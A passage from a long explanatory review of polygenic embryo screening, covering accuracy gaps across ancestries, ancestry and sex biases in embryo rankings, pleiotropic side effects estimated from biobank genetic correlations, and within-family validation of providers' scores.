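If a score's r² is 0.10 for Europeans and the average accuracies in UK Biobank apply, choosing among five embryos lowers a 10% risk to 6.9% for a South Asian couple, 7.6% for an East Asian couple and 7.7% for a couple of African ancestry.

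In 2021, Turley and colleagues estimated a similar gap for nine diseases and ten embryos. They predicted relative risk reductions of 15% to 35% for couples of European ancestry, as Capalbo and colleagues report, and 7% to 19% for couples of African ancestry. The median reduction was 22% for European ancestry, 18% for mixed Latin American ancestry, 15% for East Asian ancestry and 10% for African ancestry. For prostate cancer, which has a lifetime risk of 12.1%, the absolute reduction was 4.0 percentage points for European ancestry and 1.9 for African ancestry.

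These estimates use the average US risk for every group, so they differ between groups only because the score's accuracy differs. A group with a higher starting risk can have a larger absolute reduction. In the example above, a couple with a 20% risk and an r² of 0.025 would reduce their risk by 3.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the 4.1-point reduction for a couple with a 10% risk and the more accurate score.

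Some providers report narrowing the gap. Moore and colleagues, whose scores Herasight uses, found that their scores were more accurate than those from earlier methods, especially in African and East Asian populations. They also predicted similar relative risk reductions across ancestries for type 2 diabetes. They credit their scoring method, which uses variants' biological functions to help find causal variants that populations share. But type 2 diabetes is the disease their scores predict best, with an r² of up to 0.21, so the diabetes result is weak evidence about the other 16 diseases they cover.

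### Scores that lean in one direction

Lower accuracy makes a ranking more random, so couples gain less from it but aren't steered towards any particular kind of embryo. Directional bias steers similar couples towards the same kind of embryo.

Such a bias can arise because average scores differ between populations for reasons unrelated to disease. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, explain that two populations can differ at many risk variants and still have the same average genetic risk, because the differences cancel. Suppose 100 risk alleles are more common in population A and 100 others, with equal effects, are more common in population B. A score that happens to include 60 of the first set and 40 of the second will wrongly give population A a higher average risk.

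Small errors in the weights can have the same effect. Coop describes a series of studies, starting in 2012, that found higher polygenic scores for height in northern than in southern Europeans. The pattern did not replicate when researchers repeated the analysis with weights from UK Biobank. The original GWAS had not fully separated the effects of variants from other differences between regions. Each weight was only slightly wrong, but the errors were in the same direction and added up across the many variants in the score.

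In UK Biobank, Ding and colleagues found that scores rose or fell with genetic distance from the training data for 82 of 84 traits. For 30 traits, the score changed in the opposite direction to the trait. For example, people further from the training data had slightly more years of education but lower education scores. In the ATLAS biobank, neutrophil scores rose with distance while neutrophil counts fell, partly because the score did not include the Duffy-null variant.

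An opposite trend does not prove that a score is biased, because a population could have a higher genetic risk but a healthier environment that more than compensates for it. Researchers have identified a missing variant that accounts for part of the mismatch for neutrophils, but nobody knows how much of the trend is bias for most of the other traits.

### Couples of mixed ancestry

A false difference between populations does not affect the ranking if all of a couple's embryos have the same ancestry, but it can when a parent has mixed ancestry, as many African Americans and Latin Americans do. Such a parent's chromosomes combine segments from different populations, and each embryo inherits a different selection. Capalbo and colleagues warn that ranking these embryos by score may in effect rank them by ancestry, which would remove the health benefit and be socially undesirable.

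A rough calculation suggests that the effect is usually weaker than that. Suppose both partners have one African and one European parent. Their embryos have 50% African ancestry on average, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Suppose also that an error makes a score two standard deviations higher in people of entirely African ancestry than in people of entirely European ancestry. Ancestry then adds variation of 0.10 standard deviations to the embryos' scores, compared with 0.71 from ordinary differences between siblings. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would reduce the child's African ancestry by an average of about 0.8 percentage points, and the error would make the fall in liability only about 1% smaller.

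If the false difference were five standard deviations, the child's African ancestry would fall by about 1.9 points and the couple would lose about 6% of the benefit. Few couples would notice either effect. But the score would favour embryos with less African ancestry in every such family, and it would sometimes put the wrong embryo first, as in the following example.

| | Embryo A | Embryo B |
|---|---|---|
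| African ancestry | 56% | 46% |
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| False contribution of ancestry, relative to 50% | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Corrected score | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Embryo B has the lower original score and would rank first. Without the false contribution of ancestry, embryo A should rank first.

### Corrections for ancestry

The usual correction is to predict the average score for a person's ancestry and subtract it, as in the table. Analysts describe ancestry by principal components, the main directions in which people's DNA differs, and often adjust the spread of the scores as well. To remove the bias from a ranking of embryos, the provider has to use each embryo's own ancestry. If it uses the parents' average, the reported risks may be more realistic, but it subtracts the same amount from both embryos and B still ranks first.

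The method also assumes that any average difference between populations is false. When Kleman and colleagues tested it on a score for skin pigmentation, which has large and well-established genetic differences between populations, the correction removed all the differences between groups. They also name prostate cancer and end-stage kidney disease as exceptions to the usual pattern, because one or a few variants of large effect differ greatly in frequency between populations. If embryo B in the example had the lower score because it had not inherited such a variant, the correction would put the wrong embryo first.

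Overall ancestry is also an imprecise measure. Two embryos can both have 50% African ancestry but inherit it on different chromosomes, and the false contribution depends on which segments they inherited. Oselu and colleagues list two newer methods, GAUDI and HAUDI, that estimate a variant's effect separately according to the ancestry of the segment it lies on. GAUDI mainly handles mixtures of two populations, while HAUDI can handle more. Both need DNA and health data from many people of mixed ancestry, and such datasets are scarce. A third method, DiscoDivas, combines scores tuned in different populations according to a person's genetic distance from each. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* (2026), a study of US Latinos, treats modelling ancestry as an interim measure until larger and more diverse studies exist.

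Weights from GWAS that compare members of the same family would address the cause of the bias, because these studies avoid the false signals that come from differences between populations. For body mass index, Alemu and colleagues found that such weights raised relative accuracy for African ancestry from 5% to 34%. But the family studies were much smaller, and for 19 of 24 traits their scores had no detectable accuracy in people of African ancestry. A provider that switched to these weights today would reduce the bias but also lose much of the benefit of ranking.

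No single method for combining data from several populations works best for every trait. Momin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction*, compared seven such methods in UK Biobank. Two did best for height and body mass index, and two others for cholesterol. The team also found that 55% of variants had estimated effects on body mass index in the same direction in White British and Japanese volunteers, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most variants have effects so close to zero that the estimated direction is largely noise. Using only variants whose estimated directions agreed could improve predictions across ancestries.

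Capalbo and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether any adjustment can fully remove the dependence on ancestry. No published study appears to have measured how often a commercial ranking changes when the provider corrects for each embryo's own ancestry.

### When the ranking favours one sex

Embryos inherit their 22 pairs of non-sex chromosomes independently of their sex, so scores built from those chromosomes have the same distribution in male and female embryos. Sex affects the ranking when a provider converts scores into absolute risks. If most of the screened diseases are more common in men, this conversion will tend to make female embryos look healthier. The eleven diseases that Treff and colleagues tested for include prostate and testicular cancer, which only males develop, and coronary artery disease and heart attack, which are more common in men. They also include breast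 cancer, which has the opposite effect because it is more common in women.

Suppose a heart disease affects 12% of men and 6% of women and shortens life by five years. A male embryo has a predicted risk of 9% and a female embryo 7%. The health index described earlier subtracts the predicted risk from the average risk and multiplies the result by the years lost. If the provider uses the population average of 9%, the male embryo scores 0 and the female embryo +0.10 years, so the female ranks first. If the provider uses the average for each embryo's own sex, the male scores +0.15 and the female −0.05, so the male ranks first. Comparing within sex removes the average advantage of female embryos, so the order depends on the polygenic scores.

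The size of the shift depends on the average difference between the sexes relative to the variation among siblings. If female embryos' average index is half a sibling standard deviation higher, a female embryo will rank above a male one in about 64% of mixed-sex pairs. Couples with two embryos who always transferred the top-ranked one would then have girls about 57% of the time.

The difference in risk between the sexes is real, unlike a false difference between populations, so a couple who care only about avoiding disease would be right to prefer the embryo with the lower absolute risk. But they may be selecting for sex without knowing it, and if many couples did so, the sex ratio could change.

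Nobody has measured such a shift towards females among couples who use polygenic embryo screening. *Best quality vs. sex selection* (2024) examined ten years of deliberate choices in New Jersey, among patients who had at least one chromosomally normal embryo of each sex to transfer. Of these patients, 45.5% chose by sex, more often choosing a male. A ranking that favours female embryos might partly offset that preference, or patients who want a boy might ignore the ranking.

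Comparing scores within each sex also doesn't make them equally accurate for both sexes. Capalbo and colleagues note that accuracy can vary with sex, age, country and socioeconomic status even among people of the same ancestry.

### The same families at every clinic

When many clinics share a score, couples for whom it is less accurate cannot get a better ranking by changing clinics. Suppose that 15,000 couples at 150 clinics all face a disease with a 10% risk, that 10% of them have African ancestry, and that the shared score has an r² of 0.025 for this group and 0.10 for the other couples. Choosing among five embryos would prevent about 33 cases among the group's 1,500 children, compared with about 62 if the score were as accurate for them as for the others. The lower accuracy reduces the national total of prevented cases by less than 5%, from about 615 to 586, so the problem would be hard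 to detect in an average over all patients and would show up only in separate results for each ancestry group.

Changing providers may help more, since Herasight argues that companies differ dramatically in how well their scores work across ancestry groups. But rival providers often draw on the same few cohorts. Orchid improved its models for eight diseases with data from Biobank Japan, FinnGen and UK Biobank, none of which is an African cohort. A couple of African ancestry who compare two providers may therefore be choosing between scores with much the same gaps.

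Some providers withhold results that they consider too inaccurate. Orchid measures patients' ancestry so that they receive only appropriate results, and expects to screen for more diseases in people of non-European descent as GWAS become more diverse. Withholding results protects patients from poor predictions but means they can screen for fewer diseases. It is also difficult to do for people who fit no standard ancestry group, who made up 6% of the patients in the Los Angeles biobank. As providers expand into India and the Middle East, more of their patients will have ancestries that are poorly represented in the original studies.

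Scores that take their weights from the same GWAS are also likely to be biased in the same direction, so competing clinics could all give couples of mixed ancestry rankings that favour embryos with less of one particular ancestry.

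## Biobank evidence on pleiotropy: what else is selected

A couple who choose an embryo for its low risk of one disease also choose the rest of its genome. Because of pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits, a score for one disease may consistently favour embryos with a higher or lower risk of another. Dairy breeders who selected for milk yield reduced their cows' fertility in this way. Researchers can use biobank data to estimate which human traits tend to change together.

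### How researchers estimate a genetic correlation

Two diseases have a positive genetic correlation if the alleles that raise the risk of one tend to raise the risk of the other, and a negative one if those alleles tend to lower it. Researchers can estimate this correlation from two sets of GWAS results, even if the two studies recruited different people.

The usual method is LD score regression. For each variant, the researchers take the strength of its association with each trait and multiply the two numbers. Variants that are correlated with many neighbours pick up the effects of more causal variants. If the traits really share genetic causes, the products should therefore be larger for these variants. If the same volunteers took part in both studies, all the products shift by roughly the same amount. The slope of the products against the amount of linkage disequilibrium therefore measures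 the genetic covariance, C, and the intercept absorbs the overlap. The genetic correlation is

g = C / (h_A × h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences.

A genetic correlation of zero doesn't rule out pleiotropy. Suppose 50 variants raise the risk of two diseases, and 50 others with equally large effects raise the risk of one but lower the risk of the other. The effects cancel, so the correlation is zero. Genes can also connect two traits indirectly. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that one trait may influence the other, so a change in the environment could alter the connection.

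### What distorts the estimate

Partner choice can produce a genetic correlation between traits that share no variants. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* examined 2,936 families and found that women with higher IQs tended to have taller partners, with a correlation of 0.18. Children of such couples tend to inherit alleles for both height and intelligence. This pairing, called cross-trait assortative mating, also occurs in mental health. In *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, the median correlation between one partner's condition and a different condition in the other was 0.13, almost as high as the 0.14 for the same condition in both.

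*Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely partners resembled each other in 40,697 British couples and 373,283 Danish ones. These partner correlations accounted for 74% of the variation in estimated genetic correlations. Traits with shared genetic causes would also tend to match across partners, so the 74% doesn't mean that mating causes three quarters of each genetic correlation.

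The team separated the two explanations better by simulating two traits with entirely separate genetic causes and a correlation of 0.5 between partners. LD score regression estimated a genetic correlation of 0.21 after one generation and 0.44 after three, although the variants' effects on the two traits were unrelated. With partner correlations at the levels found in real couples, partner choice alone would produce about a quarter of the average estimate for 132 pairs of traits in UK Biobank. For alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia, it could produce 83% of the estimate after five generations. The correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is much too strong to explain this way. Misdiagnosis also inflates estimates, because it puts patients with one disorder in the GWAS of another.

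Family data can remove most of this distortion. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2024) controlled for parents' genotypes in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, so their estimates depend on which alleles each child happened to inherit. They concluded that ordinary GWAS had overestimated the genetic overlap for 22 pairs of traits. The genetic correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.29 to −0.07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most other correlations with body mass index hardly changed.

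The family-based figure is the relevant one for embryos. Partner choice mainly creates correlations between variants on different chromosomes, and a parent passes on different chromosomes independently. These correlations therefore disappear among a couple's embryos, except between variants that recombination has brought together on the same chromosome over the generations, as *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains.

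However, partner choice can also affect the weights in a score. In simulations of two traits by Border and colleagues, a GWAS of one trait gave small false weights to variants that affected only the other. Every provider that used weights from that GWAS would select on both traits, even among siblings.

### How much the risk of a second disease changes

If a couple select against disease A, the liability for disease B falls by an expected

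i(n) × √(r²/2) × g × (h_B / h_A)

The first two terms are the fall in liability for A, as before. The remaining terms give the change in liability for B per unit of change in A. If g is negative, liability for B rises, and so does the risk of B. The formula doesn't include the accuracy of a score for B, so the side effect can occur even if nobody has built such a score.

With five embryos and an r² of 0.10, liability for A falls by 0.26 standard deviations. If the genetic correlation is −0.2 and the heritabilities are equal, liability for B rises by 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 standard deviations. A 1% risk of B then becomes about 1.15%. If A's heritability were 80% and B's were 20%, the shift in B would be half as large.

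The table gives the risk of B for other correlations, with equal heritabilities.

| Starting risk of B | g = +0.2 | g = −0.1 | g = −0.2 | g = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87% | 1.07% | 1.15% | 1.23% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 30.9% | 31.8% | 32.8% |

In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz and colleagues simulated the same situation for a million couples. With a correlation of −0.3, the relative increases were 22%, 16% and 11% for diseases that affect 1%, 5% and 20% of people. The formula gives 23%, 17% and 11%. They describe negative correlations between diseases as uncommon and usually about −0.1. At that level, the increase was about 6% for the two rarer diseases. The most negative correlation they found in a public database was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease.

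A rise in the risk of disease B from 1% to 1.15% is too small for any family to notice, but the risk shifts in the same direction in every family that uses the score. Among 15,000 children, about 172 would develop disease B instead of 150. If disease A affects 10% of people, the same embryo choices would prevent about 615 cases of it, so screening would still do far more good than harm unless B were much more serious than A.

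As with *APOE* ε4, using several providers would reduce only the side effects that come from independent errors in the providers' weights, not those that come from real pleiotropy.

Chance can also link the risks of two diseases within one family. Embryos inherit long stretches of each chromosome, so an allele that protects against one disease may be inherited with a nearby allele that raises the risk of another. In a different family, the nearby allele may lower that risk, so these effects largely cancel across families.

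### Most pairs of diseases are neutral or helpful

Most genetic correlations between diseases are close to zero or positive. Capalbo and colleagues report positive correlations between type 2 diabetes and heart attack, and between most pairs of psychiatric disorders. A couple who select against one disease in such a pair also get some protection against the other. Capalbo and colleagues consider the danger from pleiotropy minimal, partly because assortative mating may explain many reported correlations. Correcting for assortative mating would also reduce the expected protection against the second disease.

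The most direct evidence comes from Widen and colleagues, who tested their 20-disease index on 39,913 UK Biobank volunteers whose data they had not used to build the scores. They repeatedly formed random groups of five and picked the person with the best index in each. Fifteen of the 20 diseases were significantly less common among those chosen, and none was significantly more common. They also picked the sibling with the better index from each of 21,539 pairs. The median relative risk reduction from choosing between siblings was about 8%, according to Capalbo and colleagues, and again no disease was significantly more common.

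Several members of the team had a financial interest in the result. *From Genotype to Phenotype* discloses that Stephen Hsu, the senior author of both papers, was a shareholder and board member of Genomic Prediction, and that Louis Lello was an employee and shareholder. It also argues that strong pleiotropy is unlikely because scores for different diseases use largely separate regions of DNA. But the team's method keeps only a small set of markers, and scores for two diseases could use different markers for the same causal variant. Widen and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying variants could overlap, though they think the small correlations between their scores make this unlikely.

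Those small correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because errors in the weights pull them toward zero. If two scores each capture a third of the genetic risk and have independent errors, a genetic correlation of −0.6 produces a correlation of only −0.2 between the scores.

The sibling test could also have missed side effects of the expected size. With two siblings and the other assumptions of the worked example, a correlation of −0.2 would raise a 1% risk to about 1.07%. The 21,539 chosen siblings would then include about 230 cases instead of 215, but chance could easily move the number by 25 in either direction. Given the test's results, large increases in common diseases are still unlikely.

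Some scores in the study conflicted. The score for inflammatory bowel disease correlated negatively with the scores for asthma and both types of diabetes, and the score for type 1 diabetes correlated negatively with the score for depression.

Capalbo and colleagues name schizophrenia and obesity as another exception. Even a weak negative correlation can matter because obesity is so common. Suppose the correlation is −0.1, the heritabilities are equal and 30% of people become obese. Using a schizophrenia score with an r² of 0.08 to choose among five embryos would then prevent about 78 cases of schizophrenia among 15,000 children but add about 120 cases of obesity. Most parents would probably accept that exchange, since schizophrenia is usually much more disabling, but they would not learn of it from a report that covered only schizophrenia.

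### Bipolar disorder, education and intelligence

When couples select embryos for a higher score on a trait such as education, they also raise the risk of any disease that has a positive genetic correlation with that trait. Bipolar disorder is the best-known case. Medical Xpress (2021) reported a calculation by Turley and colleagues that choosing the embryo with the highest education score would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by 16%. A starting risk of 1% would rise to 1.16%, about the same increase as in the worked example.

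Selecting against bipolar disorder should slightly reduce education. *Splitting schizophrenia* (2026) compared polygenic scores with years of education in 381,688 UK Biobank volunteers. Each standard deviation increase in the bipolar score was associated with 0.14 more years of education, while the schizophrenia score had no detectable association. The lowest-scoring of five embryos is on average 0.82 standard deviations below the couple's average, so choosing it would reduce schooling by about six weeks. Psychiatric geneticists have warned that the same choice could also reduce creativity, according to VUMC News, although the evidence for that link is only suggestive.

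The calculation for intelligence is similar. Karavani and colleagues calculated a gain of 2.5 IQ points from selecting among five embryos, which is 0.17 standard deviations. If intelligence and a disease that affects 1% of people were equally heritable and had a genetic correlation of 0.2, the risk of the disease would rise to 1.09%. Few parents would notice either the IQ gain or the added risk in their own child.

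Tan and colleagues found that education's genetic correlations with other traits generally shrank when they used family data. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by people who favour selecting for intelligence, that most side effects should be beneficial because cleverer people tend to be healthier. For example, choosing an embryo with a high education score would lower its expected body mass index much less than the ordinary estimate implies. The harmful correlation with bipolar disorder may also be smaller among siblings, in which case the 16% figure is too high.

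Trait scores also have less reliable weights. Tan and colleagues estimate that 48% of the variance in the effects measured by an education GWAS is unrelated to variants' direct effects, compared with 11% for height. They attribute most of this to differences between populations that the usual corrections miss. An embryo may therefore rank first partly because of alleles that affect other traits but not education. Nobody can predict those side effects from the genetic correlation between education and a disease, because they depend on which alleles received false weights.

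### Why editing carries a larger risk than selection

Visscher and colleagues call pleiotropy "the norm in genetics" and treat it as a major uncertainty for editing embryos. They warn that a variant protecting against one disease may raise the risk of another. In their model, large changes to a trait can substantially reduce survival and fertility if natural selection has favoured values near the average.

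These warnings apply much less to choosing among embryos. Visscher and colleagues predict that editing five variants could lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, whereas selection in the worked example lowers liability by only 0.26. They estimate that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation through selection. If the side-effect formula held for a shift of five standard deviations, a correlation of −0.2 would raise a 1% risk of another disease to about 9%. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on the variants edited.

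Selection also chooses only among combinations of alleles that the couple could have passed on without IVF, whereas editing could create combinations that no living person has. Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting editing to combinations already found in healthy people.

### Whether a health index solves the problem

The usual reply to worries about pleiotropy is to rank embryos by an index that combines many diseases. Such an index can lower several risks even when the diseases are unrelated, as in the earlier example with ten diseases, or when their scores conflict mildly. It therefore doesn't need correlations between the risks of different conditions, although *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* describes such indexes as relying on them.

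The next table assumes five embryos, two diseases that each affect 1% of people, and scores with an r² of 0.10. The correlation between the two diseases is −0.2, as is the correlation between their scores.

| How the couple choose | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1% |
| By the score for A | 0.44% | 1.15% |
| By an index that weights A and B equally | 0.61% | 0.61% |

The index protects less against A, but it reduces B instead of increasing it. This is possible only because researchers have studied B well enough to build a score for it.

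Widen and colleagues began to check traits outside their index, including 11 more diseases, five kinds of addiction, and five measured traits (two measures of lung capacity, grip strength, height and a reasoning test). Most of the diseases and addictions had no detectable relationship with the index. The diseases that did were less common in people with a better index. Men with a history of alcohol addiction had a slightly better index than other men, but this could be due to chance because the team made so many comparisons. Among the measured traits, height had the strongest correlation with the index, at only 0.06.

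These results make a large hidden harm to those 21 traits unlikely, but the list doesn't include fertility. UK Biobank also recruited people aged 40 or over, so it misses many people who died young. Only long-term follow-up of the children would reveal a side effect on a trait that nobody has studied.

Even for diseases in the index, protection depends on the weights. Because the index counts years of life lost, a common disease influences the ranking more than a rare one that is equally deadly. Suppose disease A affects 10% of people and disease B affects 1%, with the same correlation of −0.2. If both diseases shorten life by the same number of years, B has only about 15% of A's influence on the ranking. B's risk falls only if its influence is more than 20% of A's, so here it rises from 1% to about 1.03%. If the provider instead estimates that B shortens life by twice as many years as A,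 B has about 30% of A's influence and its risk falls to about 0.93%.

Inflammatory bowel disease is in a similar position in the real index, where asthma and the two types of diabetes together have far more weight than it does. Selecting by the index reduced the risk of inflammatory bowel disease less than selecting by the score for that disease alone. A provider's estimate of years lost can therefore determine whether a disease becomes rarer or more common among the children selected, and every clinic that uses the index applies the same estimate.

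## Tests of scores in siblings and in embryos

A score is useful for ranking embryos only if it predicts differences between siblings and a laboratory can calculate it correctly from a few cells. Researchers test the first requirement in adult siblings, some of whom have already developed the diseases in question, and the second by comparing embryos with the children later born from them.

### Why siblings are the closest available test

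Wherever a parent carries two different alleles, a child receives one of them at random. Full siblings' scores differ almost entirely because of these random draws, so comparing siblings excludes the effects of ancestry, partner choice and a shared home, as *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* explains. A couple's embryos differ from one another for the same reason.

The simplest test relates the difference in disease or in a trait, Y, to the difference in scores, X:

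Y₁ − Y₂ = δ(X₁ − X₂) + ε

Here δ is the score's within-family effect and ε is everything the score misses. Researchers compare δ with β, the effect of the same score among unrelated people. If the ratio δ/β is 1, a given difference in score predicts the same difference in outcome between siblings as between unrelated people. If it is 0.5, the expected benefit of ranking embryos is half what β would imply.

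This test needs a large number of families when the outcome is a disease. If a disease affects 3% of people, fewer than 6% of sibling pairs have exactly one affected member, and the other pairs contribute nothing to the comparison. Newer studies therefore reconstruct the parents' scores from the siblings' DNA. Where two siblings inherited different copies from both parents, their DNA together contains all four parental copies. Elsewhere, the method fills in the missing copies with population averages. The analysts then hold the parents' scores constant, so any remaining association with a person's own score comes from the random inheritance of parental DNA.

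Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* that most such tests assume one sibling's genes do not affect another's outcomes. If a boy with a genetic tendency to smoke encourages his brother to smoke too, the brothers' health will differ less than their scores would predict, and the test will understate the score's effect. If one brother's smoking puts the other off cigarettes, the test will overstate the effect.

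### Choosing between adult siblings

Treff and colleagues simulated a couple's choice between embryos using 11,883 sibling pairs from UK Biobank. The siblings all described themselves as white. They built the scores from data on other white participants who had no sibling in the study. They compared brothers with brothers and sisters with sisters, and picked the sibling in each pair with the better health index, which covered 11 diseases. They then counted how often the chosen siblings had each disease and compared the result with a random choice.

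Every disease was less common among the chosen siblings. Capalbo and colleagues estimated relative reductions from almost zero for melanoma to 47% for heart attack, with a median of 20%. Chance could explain the results for melanoma, for testicular cancer and, in women, for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

The 47% reduction in heart attack risk is hard to reconcile with the liability model. If 5% of the siblings had had a heart attack, choosing between two of them using a score with an r² of 0.10 should lower the risk by about 26%. A 47% reduction would require an r² of about 0.35, but even the best disease scores now reach only 0.21 to 0.23. An index covering 11 diseases should also predict heart attacks less well than a score built for them alone. In the larger sibling test by Widen and colleagues, the median reduction was only about 8%.

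Most of the 2020 team worked for Genomic Prediction. The company had earlier tested a score for type 1 diabetes in 2,601 families, where choosing a sibling by score reduced the incidence by 45 to 72%. Type 1 diabetes is well suited to such a score because the HLA genes have large effects on risk.

### Disease scores lose little within families

Three other providers have estimated how much accuracy their scores lose between siblings. Moore and colleagues tested Herasight's scores for 17 diseases and found no decrease for any except osteoporosis. Herasight says the predictive power of its osteoporosis score has to be adjusted downward. The company reconstructed parents' scores using a method developed by Alexander Strudwick Young, who is a member of its team.

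Cordogan and colleagues tested nine disease scores, built from data on about 1.5 million people, in 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. For eight of the nine diseases, the scores predicted about as well within families as in the population. The best score, for type 2 diabetes, had an r² of 0.229. Cordogan's colleagues include Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, and Nathan Treff, who led the 2020 sibling study.

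They also predict that couples of European ancestry who choose among five embryos could lower their child's risk of these diseases by 27 to 67%. These figures come from a model of embryo selection, and nobody has measured the reductions in families. The upper figure is consistent with the liability formula, which gives a 67% reduction for a disease with a 1% risk and a score with an r² of 0.16.

Orchid has published its estimates, with margins of error, for people in UK Biobank who described themselves as White British. The table gives the effect per standard deviation of each score.

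| Condition | Cases | Within-family effect, δ (95% interval) | Population effect, β | Ratio, δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 2,719 | 0.15 (0.13 to 0.17) | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| Breast cancer | 1,881 | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.47) | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Prostate cancer | 1,182 | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.26) | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Coronary artery disease | 2,003 | 0.13 (0.11 to 0.16) | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Severe obesity | 728 | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) | 0.18 | 0.93 |
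| Major depression | 624 | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.41) | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The results for diabetes, heart disease and the two cancers are strong evidence that these scores mostly measure direct genetic effects. The evidence for depression is much weaker. Its within-family effect could be as low as 0.11, about 40% of the population effect, in which case a couple would get less than half the benefit the population figure implies. "No decrease" means the researchers detected none, and with a few hundred cases they could easily miss a large decrease.

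Orchid did not test its scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder because UK Biobank has too few cases. It has 1,376 White British participants with schizophrenia, and if about 9% of them were in the family sample, as with the common diseases in the table, a test would have had only about 120 cases. Scores for these two disorders most need testing, since Kumar and colleagues note that earlier studies found that scores lost accuracy within families, particularly for psychiatric and cognitive traits. Orchid also left out type 1 diabetes, coeliac disease and Alzheimer's disease, because its statistical model doesn't suit diseases in which a few variants with large effects account for much of the genetic risk.

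### Scores for intelligence and education lose more

The best evidence on cognitive traits from outside UK Biobank comes from the Twins Early Development Study, which has followed British twins since childhood. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes how researchers used the study's data to compare predictions within and between families from age 7 to 26. According to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational results came from differences between families. The scores for height and body mass index lost less of their predictive power in comparisons within families.

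If an intelligence score's effect within families is half its effect in the population, the gain of 2.5 IQ points that Karavani and colleagues calculated for five embryos falls to about 1.25. The size of the reduction varies with the sample and the test of ability, but a provider that relied on accuracy measured in unrelated people would overstate the benefit to every couple selecting for intelligence. The same practice would cause little error for type 2 diabetes.

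*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* used a large Norwegian cohort with DNA from children and both parents, so the researchers did not have to reconstruct the parents' scores. Ignoring those scores inflated the association between a child's height score and height by 9%. For some other traits, leaving them out made the association look weaker than it was.

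Providers cannot reliably avoid these losses with the usual statistical corrections for ancestry. *Within-family validation of polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* compared four diseases with educational attainment, using sibling pairs in which only one sibling had the disease. The researchers built scores from GWAS that adjusted for different numbers of principal components, and adding more components did not consistently reduce the loss within families. The loss also did not closely follow the genomic inflation factor, a standard warning sign that ancestry has distorted a GWAS. A provider therefore has to test each finished score in families, even if the GWAS behind it passed the usual checks.

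### The same siblings in several tests

Several of these tests probably used many of the same people. Treff and colleagues and Orchid both used siblings from UK Biobank. Orchid counted 41,009 White British participants with at least one sibling also in UK Biobank. Cordogan and colleagues tested almost the same number of siblings, 40,872.

Successful tests by rival companies are therefore not independent confirmations. If affected siblings in UK Biobank happen to carry slightly more of the scored alleles than affected siblings elsewhere, every provider's score will look slightly more accurate than it is. If UK Biobank's hospital records miss mild cases of a disease, each provider will have tested how well its score predicts severe cases. Random inheritance removes the effects of ancestry and upbringing, but it doesn't correct errors in the diagnoses or in the choice of volunteers.

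The overlap is greater still when a provider also trains its scores on UK Biobank, as Treff and colleagues did. They kept the siblings out of the training data, so the scores could not have been fitted to the siblings' own diagnoses. But the siblings had joined the same study as the training participants, and the same system had recorded both groups' illnesses. A score that had partly learned to predict who receives a particular diagnosis in British hospitals would do well on this test and might do worse elsewhere.

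The tests also provide little evidence about couples of other ancestries. Treff and colleagues and Orchid tested only white volunteers. Cordogan and colleagues found that their scores still predicted disease better than chance in non-European participants in All of Us, but this result doesn't show how well the scores distinguish between siblings in those groups.

### What adult siblings cannot reveal

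Everyone in these tests survived to birth, reached middle age and volunteered for a study that a sibling also joined. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-A may overestimate impact of embryo abnormalities* reports that most embryos fail to develop or implant. If a score favoured alleles that make implantation less likely, the affected embryos would be missing from the sibling data, so the test would not detect the problem.

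The siblings in UK Biobank were born between the late 1930s and about 1970. Comparing two siblings controls for whatever they had in common, including the decades they lived through, but the size of a score's effect can still depend on those decades. No test in today's adults can show how much a score's accuracy will change in later decades.

Sibling tests also miss side effects on traits that nobody recorded, just as tests in unrelated volunteers do.

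Most of the families have two siblings in the study, so the tests mainly check a choice between two. Researchers use the normal distribution to calculate the expected advantage of picking the best of five, which is about twice that of picking the better of two. This extrapolation is reasonable for scores built from thousands of variants, but the sibling pairs do not test it.

### Reconstructing an embryo's genome

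The laboratory evidence comes from far fewer people. Kumar and colleagues reconstructed the genomes of 110 embryos but could check only the ten that had become children whose DNA was available. Most of the team worked for the genetic testing companies MyOme and Natera.

The team read each parent's genome about 30 times over and measured the embryos' DNA with an array. They then used a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy data, to determine which of each parent's two copies of a chromosome the embryo had inherited at each point. They used these inherited stretches to fill in an average of 5.8 million positions per embryo. Day-3 biopsies provide a single cell instead of several, and their accuracy at the positions used in scores was between 97.2 and 99.1%, slightly lower than for day-5 biopsies.

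Percentages like these overstate accuracy because many positions are easy to predict. If both parents carry two copies of the same allele, the embryo must have it too, so no biopsy is needed to know that. A better measure is the squared correlation between the embryo's scores and the child's, which was 0.947 across 12 diseases.

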